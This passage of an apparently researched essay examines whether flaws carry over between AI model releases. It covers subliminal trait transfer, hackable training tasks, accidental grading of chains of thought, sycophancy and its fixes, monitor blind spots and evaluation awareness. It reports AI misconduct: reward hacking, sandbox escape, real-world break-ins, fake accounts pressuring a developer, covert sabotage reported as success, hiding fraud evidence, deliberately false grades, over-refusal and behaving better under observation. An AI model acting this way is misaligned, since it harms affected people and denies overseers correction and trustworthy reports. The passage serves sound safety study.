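| Starting weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer from teacher to student can occur without a shared model, but it is usually much weaker. An update built on the same pretrained weights is therefore at much greater risk than a model pretrained from scratch. In one exceptional run, however, the preference rose by 61 points even though teacher and student shared neither a model nor pretrained weights.

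Researchers also disagree about whether the effect matters outside experiments. Many of these experiments use LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with a medium-sized set of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model that had learned to like wolves named them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia while training all the weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

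Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained a Qwen model, the teacher, to love owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the teacher generated. Each later generation was another fresh copy, trained on numbers from the copy before it. They did this with three different teachers. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation of copies in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

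After the first step, the average loss is about a tenth per generation. This matches the positive value of *p* in the simple balance, although here it measures the fading of a single trait. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the numbers-only filter, so a typical teacher might pass on less.

When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal signals still differed from the original's in the direction associated with the teachers' love of owls. The researchers then added the average difference in signals between a tenth-generation model and the original to the original's own signals, and the original mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers without any system prompt. A test that finds no sign of a trait in a model's answers therefore doesn't prove that the trait is gone.

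None of these ten steps made the owl preference stronger than it had been in the teacher. Roe and colleagues got similar results with data that openly expressed a trait, as long as each cycle restarted from the original weights. Most traits held steady or faded. In experiments with model-written documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was fragile, and in one case adding two training examples to the first cycle turned it into decay. But with enough data, a trait could persist for at least twenty cycles.

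### Older models as judges

A developer can avoid training a new model on an older model's text and still use the older model to score the new one's answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether scores alone can pass on a preference. The student model wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers at a time, and a judge model with a preference, such as for elephants, scored each list. Training then made the student more likely to write the higher-scoring lists, without showing it any text from the judge.

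In 18 of 46 valid versions of the experiment, including some that used only numbers, the student's preference moved towards the judge's favourite animal. To check that the judge's preference was responsible, the researchers removed only the part of the scores that differed between judges with different favourite animals, and the transfer disappeared.

The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animal names by a few per cent, and in several versions the student's actual choices did not noticeably change. But when the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, those tendencies did appear in the student's answers. Kim and Choi found no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, so a developer might reduce the risk by using judges unrelated to the model in training. An unrelated judge wouldn't help if it openly rewards bad answers, because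 a flattering answer can score well with judges from any family.

### Training tasks that become faulty

An unchanged training task can become more dangerous as models improve. Suppose a task has a loophole that an older model finds once in a million attempts and a newer one finds once in a thousand. A developer who tests the task 1,000 times with the older model has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the loophole. If the newer model then attempts the task 100,000 times in training, it finds the loophole about 100 times, and each reward makes it more likely to use the loophole again.

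In the September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that some tasks for training Claude to operate a computer through its screen opened on a login page without giving the model a password. Models earned rewards for guessing common passwords such as "admin123" or, in more extreme cases, for creating new access keys to get past the page. Anthropic's monitoring caught this fairly early in the training run. The company then tested its models on login pages in tasks that had not rewarded guessing. Every Claude model in production tried to get credentials every time, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious hacks in about 20% of attempts.

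Anthropic then checked every computer-use task in its training mix. About half either rewarded hacking or left accessible openings for it. Anthropic had tested the tasks with older, weaker models, which could not find some of the hacks, and had not rechecked old tasks after improving its tests. It has removed the affected tasks from future training runs until it can fix them, but Mythos 5.1 was released with the habit.

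The result for all production models suggests, but doesn't prove, inheritance through shared tasks. Anthropic does not say which earlier models trained on the faulty tasks, and a model that can't finish a task honestly might try a password even if it was never rewarded for doing so.

Anthropic had already done one large clean-up. By spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze changes to them for about a month. Anthropic says it flagged over 10% of its tasks for faults during the freeze and put them back only after they were fixed. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in use for longer. Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June, so its reinforcement learning probably took place after the freeze, which would mean the faulty computer-use tasks either survived the clean-up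 or were added later.

To see how much damage such tasks can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models went nearly as far. The test was deliberately extreme, since ordinary training mixes faulty tasks with many sound ones. But it shows why faulty tasks are a more serious route than the goblin reward: they can teach a model to do harmful things to succeed.

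### Grading the model's reasoning by accident

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it to look for bad intentions. OpenAI has a rule against grading the chain of thought during training. Penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating may teach it to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule. The newsletter ninzaverse counts at least seven affected releases, and the online post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* lists them as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant versions from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI found the mistake after it built a system to detect this kind of grading and ran it on past training. The fault was in OpenAI's training process, and it affected release after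 release because nobody was checking for it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read an early draft of OpenAI's account. Its response, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI that the damage was probably small. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader handled only 1.5% of training episodes. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got a similar result on that measure.

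Redwood Research says this evidence removes about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern is about effects too rare for these checks to detect. If a model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its reward only then, this would happen in about 15 of every million episodes. Frontier training runs are so large that even this might teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. Redwood Research estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the mistake suppressed concerning reasoning of this kind. If it did, later models could inherit the problem, because OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. The reviewer is moderately concerned that this practice will make flaws in general hard to fix.

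Anthropic made the same mistake, exposing the reasoning of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to graders in 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading 100 random samples of what the graders saw would probably have caught it. If 8% of samples are affected, 100 of them will almost certainly include at least one. At 1.5%, the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the chance is still about 78%. Anthropic traced the leak to several faulty settings in its training software and added safeguards during the April freeze.

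### How far developers can break the chain

Pretraining a new model from scratch removes whatever was only in the old weights and greatly weakens most hidden transfer. However, bad rewards, faulty tasks and mistakes in the grading software carry over if the developer reuses them. Replacing all the rewards, tasks and grading software as well would be a clean start, but it would also discard many earlier corrections. A repaired task stays repaired for every later model that trains on it, and good examples written by an older model can pass on good habits.

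Filtering works on flaws that are visible in the data, like the goblins, but much less well on hidden ones. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes student models that learned from a biased teacher model's paraphrases of ordinary text. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. The researchers suggest that developers could instead record which model wrote each piece of data and test that model for bad traits. This would help only with traits that somebody thinks to test for.

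A method that doesn't require knowing the trait in advance would be more useful. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents one called STIFLE, which could identify and prevent hidden transfer without making the student worse at its task. The experiments used a fairly small Qwen model and implanted preferences for animals, so it is still unclear how well STIFLE would work on a frontier model with several faint traits at once.

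Removing the source of a flaw is the most direct correction, but a developer can sometimes reduce a flaw without finding its source. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after being told they were in a simulation. One cause was biased reasoning: the models explained away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause for this bias. But it had generally become less common with each release, and adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced it further.

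In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was unusually bad on related tests, so this comparison probably overstates the general trend. Still, the lower rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that each model inherits all of its predecessor's flaws and adds its own.

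## Whether corrections last or create new faults

A correction can look successful at release and still fail. The old fault may return, in which case *r* is lower than it looked. The correction may cover only the cases the developer tested, which turns a detectable flaw into an undetectable one. Or it may cause a different fault, which adds to *a*.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to make its personality feel more intuitive. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it uncritically praised almost any idea, including destructive ones. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

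OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, an old tendency returned because new rewards outweighed the one suppressing it.

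The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. But the A/B test partly measured thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although it had discussed the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results were good, a decision it later called wrong.

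OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the correction was complete about four days after the release. Restoring old weights is an unusually reliable correction because it brings back behaviour the developer already knows. But it discards whatever the update improved, and it only helps if the older version lacks the fault.

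OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

OpenAI also promised to let users choose from several default personalities. A reward for one of these, Nerdy, later helped to spread the goblins. OpenAI's response to one fault therefore seems to have contributed to another, though a harmless one.

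### After the blackmail tests

Anthropic's correction of blackmail has lasted longer. No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test. Some evidence also suggests that this kind of correction survives further training. Anthropic trained experimental models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, its published account of the values it wants Claude to have. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. When models trained this way then went through reinforcement learning, they kept the improvement and their alignment continued to improve. This experiment covers one model's development, not a series of releases, but reinforcement learning is the stage where a developer would most expect to lose a correction.

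However, blackmail partly returned in an experiment cited in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, so the model's good behaviour may depend partly on recognising such scenarios.

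Lynch and colleagues mainly looked for failures that the original tests would miss. They invented workplace scenarios, had an auditing model act them out with models from six developers, and read the transcripts. When they found a clear failure, they ran the scenario 20 times with each of about a dozen models to estimate how often it happened.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own internal states. After the project lead overruled its objection, Gemini planted a file of zeros for the training program to load, so the experiment ran but had no effect. It then reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 hid its interference, in one run.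 But open interference was common. Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.8 in 5.

In another scenario, involving fraud, the founder of a failing startup asked the model to remove a $35,000 payment to himself from the company's records. DeepSeek V4 altered records in a way that could hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in one. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 went too far the other way and used the founder's laptop to warn investors after he had told it to stop.

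Claude models did worst at grading other models. The researchers showed them transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always "no". Opus 4.8 answered "yes" in 74.4% of cases when told that a "no" would be used to train the refusals away, and in 3.3% when told that a "yes" would be. Models from other developers were wrong in 1% to 14% of cases in the first condition, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

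A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong answers from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the share of its responses with no valid answer rose to 75.6%, mostly because it refused to grade the transcript. The correction replaced one problem with another, although a refusal is much easier to deal with than a false grade because the developer can see it.

These failures do not show that flaws are accumulating. The researchers were searching for failures and tailored the scenarios to particular models, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. The flaws may not be new either. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, interfered with the experiment in 8 of 20 runs. In the fourth scenario, it coached a worried employee to take a safety concern outside the company after its own attempts failed.

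The study does show that a model can pass the blackmail test and still overstep its authority for other reasons. Models in the blackmail test acted to protect themselves or their goals, whereas the Claude models in this study mostly acted on ethical objections. Anthropic's correction had taught its models the ethical reasons for good behaviour, which may have made them more willing to disobey instructions on ethical grounds. Lynch and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it cannot account for the worst sabotage, which was by Gemini, a model from another developer.

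### Less flattery, more discouragement

Flattery and discouragement are opposite errors, so training against one can cause the other. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less flattery than in Sonnet 4.6. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the rate of lying fell from 13.3% to 3.1%. But replies with an overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone became slightly more common. Anthropic calls these "wet blanket" responses and says the increase may be linked to the drop in flattery. Staff who tried the model also found it cooler and more reserved in personal conversations.

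The increase was small, and Anthropic has not established the cause. Such a trade-off is easy to miss. Suppose users bring 50 good plans and 50 bad ones to both the old and new versions of a model. The old version praises 30 of the bad plans and discourages 2 of the good ones. The new version praises 10 bad plans and discourages 10 good ones. Total errors fall from 32 to 20, but a developer who tests only with bad plans would see flattery fall by two-thirds and miss that the new version discourages good plans five times as often.

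The trade-off is avoidable in principle, because a model that is better at telling good plans from bad ones can make both errors less often. If its judgement doesn't improve, more pressure against flattery makes it agree less with good and bad plans alike. This may partly explain why models went from agreeing with leading questions to resisting them over four years.

Sonnet 5 showed similar trade-offs in other tests. In tests of its coding tool, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. On a test of factual knowledge, its wrong answers fell from 35.0% to 26.5%, while its right answers fell only from about 49% to 46.9%. Anthropic says the second half of the training run was unhealthy, which may have affected the factual results.

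Some older weaknesses also became more common. Sonnet 5 followed harmful system prompts or instructions to deceive users somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.6 did, though the rates were still low and similar to those of other Claude models from the past year.

### Answers that were right and became wrong

An average can hide changes in individual answers, just as it hid GPT-5's reduced restraint in giving advice. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small open models on the same questions and counted how many the old version got right and the new version got wrong. The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

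| Update | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | MMLU-Pro: right answers lost | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly. Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong but got about 428 right that Qwen2.5 had missed. Almost 800 answers changed between right and wrong, for a net gain of 63 correct answers.

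A lost answer does not always mean a lost ability, because some of the old model's right answers were probably lucky guesses. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without working through them, and were right less than half the time. The lost answers were concentrated among those in which the old model had little confidence. On GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 got more than 90% right, Qwen3 lost only 2.6%. An update is therefore likely to disturb weakly established behaviour most.

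Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would break. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence predicted this well when they already knew which questions the old model had answered correctly. Among those questions, a randomly chosen one that the new model got wrong looked riskier than a randomly chosen one it still got right 82% to 85% of the time. Across all questions, the equivalent figure was only 59% to 63%, where chance would give 50%. For code and harder maths, comparing the two models' probabilities for the same text often helped, but no method was best for every task and update.

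They then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three cases. Only one produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. In another, the old model's mistakes cancelled the benefit, and in the third they slightly outweighed it.

Updates can also change how a model follows a fixed set of instructions. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models from six families grade how well a passage answered a search query. They kept the instructions the same and compared the grades with those of human assessors. With simple instructions, 2.3% of judgments went from right to wrong when Gemini Flash moved from version 3.7 to 3.8, and 28.0% did when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini.

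Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the older model's correct judgments, but the figures match their accuracy results only as shares of all judgments. GPT-4o Mini was right 56% to 60% of the time, depending on the dataset, and GPT-5 Mini 36% to 39%. Losing 28% of the correct judgments would have lowered accuracy by at most 17 points, but accuracy fell by more than 20. The update therefore made about half of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgments wrong.

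With more detailed instructions, which had the model grade each passage against a list of questions, the same update raised accuracy slightly. So the simple prompt that worked with the old model no longer worked with the new one, even though the new model was not worse at the task in general.

A correction that relies on a prompt, such as OpenAI's instruction to its coding tool not to mention goblins, may not work as intended with a new model. The developer has tested the instruction with one model, and the next may follow it too loosely or too strictly. The developer therefore needs to test the prompt again with each new model, even if the wording hasn't changed.

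### Fixes in ordinary software

In the 1970s the computer scientist Meir Lehman began to formulate his laws of software evolution from the history of IBM's operating system OS/360. According to these laws, a program in real use has to keep changing or it becomes less useful. As it changes, complexity accumulates and its quality appears to decline, unless people do enough work to prevent this.

Correcting software also produces errors. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined samples of fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong and had affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of several processes running at once, 39% were wrong. Developers who had never worked on the relevant files wrote 27% of the wrong fixes.

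A fix for one regression can also cause a second, and the fix for that one can cause a third, as Xiao, Zheng and colleagues describe in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*.

Such chains do not necessarily make faults accumulate. Suppose one fix in five is wrong and leaves one visible fault that needs another fix. Each original fault then takes 1.25 fixes on average. Faults last longer as a result, so in the simple balance with *r* = 0.5, the stock of detectable faults settles at 20 instead of 16.

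The result is worse if bad fixes leave hidden faults. In the earlier example with *p* = 0, the developer makes 144 fixes over twenty releases. If a fifth of them replace a visible fault with a hidden one, the number of hidden faults reaches about 69 instead of 40. In AI models, fixes that cover only the tested cases have this effect, so the number of bad fixes matters less than whether the faults they leave can be detected.

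There is good evidence that long-lived software can improve. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, followed the operating system OpenBSD, whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, through 15 versions over seven and a half years. At the end, 61% of its lines of code were unchanged since before the first of those versions, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities also dated from then. Reports of vulnerabilities in this original code became less frequent. In the code each version added or changed, the researchers counted at most one reported vulnerability per 30,000 lines, though they expected more to be found.

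Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* reached a less hopeful conclusion. His data could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for many years. If they do, the software has so many vulnerabilities that fixing the known ones barely reduces the number left. But failing to rule out a constant rate is weaker evidence than finding a falling one.

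Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the web browser Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable with time, but current developers did not necessarily write more secure code. A stock of flaws can shrink even if *a* does not, as long as people keep removing old flaws.

Some of that removal is accidental. The Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) points out that many mistakes disappear when developers delete or rewrite the code that contains them. This is equivalent to a positive *p*. When Linux developers fix a mistake, they record which earlier change introduced it, and that log now covers 90,760 fixes.

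### Why retraining is different

A software fix changes known lines and leaves the rest unchanged. The 61% of OpenBSD's code that nobody had altered could keep its old faults for years, and changes around it could expose them, but it could not acquire new ones by itself. Retraining, by contrast, adjusts weights that many behaviours share, so correcting a model's flattery can also change how it answers questions about medicine or code.

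Retraining can therefore remove faults by accident as well as add them, and *p* could in principle be higher for a model than for a program. But Tülu 3's persistent habits suggest that accidental removal is less common than one might hope.

Developers also find it harder to undo one change in a model than in ordinary software, where they can usually remove a faulty change and keep the others. OpenAI could not remove the thumbs-up reward from the finished GPT-4o update, so it went back to the previous version and gave up the rest of the update too. To keep the other changes, it would have had to train the model again without that reward, and it wasn't sure which changes were to blame.

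Testing is harder for the same reason. After changing a few lines, a programmer can concentrate on the parts of the program that depend on them. A developer who retrains a model can't tell which behaviors depend on the change, and Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably predicts where the damage will be. The closest equivalent in software is a bug that depends on interactions between distant parts of a program, such as a concurrency bug, and concurrency bugs were the ones programmers most often fixed incorrectly. The share of bad corrections in AI could be higher still, but the software figures are not enough to estimate how much higher.

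The comparison works better for the parts of an AI system outside the weights, because a developer can change system prompts, safety classifiers, training tasks and grading programs separately. A developer can be sure that a training task has been repaired, but the next model still has to learn from it along with everything else, so the repair's effect on the model is uncertain.

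## Whether detection keeps pace with stronger models and faster releases

The number of flaws testers find in a model is the number present multiplied by the share they catch, so a falling count can mean that the model has fewer flaws or that its flaws have become harder to find.

Anthropic measured less cheating during reinforcement learning in its Mythos 5.1 model than in earlier ones, which could mean either that the model cheated less or that more of its cheating went undetected. On a large group of coding tasks, Claude models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 earned a reward by cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of training episodes. For Mythos 5.1, the measured rate was about 0.06%, but Anthropic used a weaker model, Opus 4.8, to find the cases. If Opus 4.8 caught every case in the older models but only half of those in Mythos 5.1, a true rate of 0.12% would be measured as 0.06%. Anthropic doesn't report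 missing that many. But it found Mythos 5.1 unusually good at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed and at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Every model compared also still tried to cheat in roughly 20% or more of episodes, though cheating rarely earned a reward.

### What the audit covers poorly

In the same system card, Anthropic lists blind spots in its automated behavioural audit. The audit has limited coverage of groups of agents and of very long tasks, where a model may give in to a bad request only after many exchanges. In the tests with groups, the investigator model plays the other agents, and real ones might behave differently. Most sessions are in English. The audit tests whether users can trick a model into helping with misuse, but not whether a model that has been tricked then behaves worse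 in subtler ways.

A fault that appears in only one language can almost disappear in the overall score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of sessions in one language and never in any other, and 41 of the audit's 4,100 sessions use that language. The audit would find about two cases, an overall rate of 0.05%. A developer could easily attribute that to chance, even though people who speak that language would encounter the fault in one session out of twenty.

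Rare behaviour is a harder problem. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of its alignment assessment and access to many internal discussions, then asked whether the draft was fair. Mythos 5 said it was accurate but omitted some blind spots that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to characterise in any feasible number of sessions, which it considers an inherent limit of behavioural tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in 100,000 sessions, the audit would need about 300,000 sessions per model, more than seventy times as many as it runs now.

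Anthropic can fill some of the other gaps, and it added longer tasks and impossible tasks to its tests before releasing Opus 5.5. But developers are also giving models more long tasks and more work in teams of agents, as OpenAI found with its long-running model, so the range of behaviour that needs testing is growing too.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the four break-ins by Claude models happened. The models were taking security tests that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The tests also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

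Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The incident was from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody had noticed it for about seven months, during which Anthropic released at least seven models.

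Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning about whether the systems were real. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. For instance, Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic had therefore detected the tendencies but underestimated how far they could go, and it says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be.

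Anthropic's pre-release audit did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company's tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found another case while testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and reported it on 4 August. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as it normally did in such tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer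 to approve malicious code.

The failure was common, occurring in a fifth of runs. AISI needed only 43 runs to see it, whereas the audit's thousands of sessions had not prepared Anthropic for anything so serious. More sessions of the same kind would probably not have helped much, because the audit's simulated tools and isolated computers prevent a model from reaching real people.

In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught the recent cases. Anthropic found the four break-ins itself by searching transcripts, but external evaluators did catch the AISI case and the milder sandbox incident, which a partner saw in one of thousands of trials. When that partner searched its older results, it found that Fable 5 had used the same weakness on the same test, so the behaviour had already gone unnoticed in at least one release.

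Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, catch this kind of behaviour reliably. Another new monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because it relied on Mythos 5's repeated statements that the systems the model was attacking were simulated. A stronger model that argues more persuasively for a wrong conclusion could therefore be harder to catch, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

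### How much recognising a test changes behaviour

AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If awareness explains the difference, the newer models could still behave badly in real use.

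To investigate this, researchers can suppress a model's internal signals of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Asking the model whether it is being tested isn't enough, because its answer may leave out some of what affects its behaviour. To find these signals in Opus 4.8, Anthropic recorded the model's internal activity while it processed text indicating that it was being tested, and again while it processed similar text without that indication. The difference between the two recordings gave a direction in that activity associated with being tested, which the researchers then weakened while the model worked through audit scenarios.

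Anthropic used three such directions: one for being in a test, one for being monitored, and one for agents that behave differently when watched. It ran 200 scenarios, chosen so that the model said it might be in a test somewhat more often than usual. Weakening any of the three directions made the model say this less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour.

The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception, reasoning that didn't match the final answer, and leaving out important facts. In many of the worst-affected scenarios, the model noticed a problem in its reasoning but went ahead or didn't tell the user. Behaviours that had been almost absent, such as seeking power, stayed rare. Anthropic tentatively concludes that recognising a test may make Opus 4.8 modestly more honest and thorough.

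Part of the increase may be a side effect of the intervention itself. The researchers also weakened directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. This too increased misaligned behaviour, though generally by less, and every intervention made the model's writing worse. If misbehaviour rose by 5 points with a test-related direction and by 2 with an irrelevant one, for example, only about 3 points would be attributable to evaluation awareness. The method can also underestimate the effect of evaluation awareness, because a model might recognise a test through signals that none of the three directions captures.

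This is the kind of estimate that cheema found missing from the Mythos 5.2 card. The estimate makes it unlikely that Opus 4.8's good results were mainly an act, but the model probably behaved somewhat better in testing than it would elsewhere.

More realistic tests help, but a model's internal signals can still partly distinguish them from real use. Anthropic used the same internal signals to compare audit sessions with real coding sessions by its own staff. About 30% of the audit sessions based on real work looked no more like a test than the median real session. If the signals hadn't distinguished the two at all, the figure would have been about 50%. Audit sessions based on invented scenarios were easier to distinguish from real sessions.

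A model may also think during training about how a grader will score its answer. Anthropic looked for this in tens of thousands of Opus 4.8's training episodes, using a tool that translates the model's internal signals into short descriptions. In about 5% of the episodes, the signals suggested that the model was thinking about a grader that neither the task nor the model's own writing mentioned. In about 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its answer to exploit the grader. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and doesn't trust the exact rates, but the results suggest that reading a model's written reasoning can miss this behaviour.

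### METR's doubts about the low risk rating

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. It based this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it had trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It listed as limitations that models might recognize evaluations more often than it believed and might have stronger hidden abilities.

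METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Unlike Anthropic, they attributed this mainly to the models' still limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

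The objection about detection is that a reassuring result may be weak evidence. In a hypothetical example, an outsider starts with a 20% suspicion that the risk is higher than a developer thinks, and the developer's methods return a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they would also return "low" 70% of the time when the risk is higher, a "low" rating reduces the suspicion only to about 16%. If they would do so just 10% of the time, the suspicion falls below 3%. METR's criticism amounts to saying that Anthropic hasn't shown its methods to be closer to the second case.

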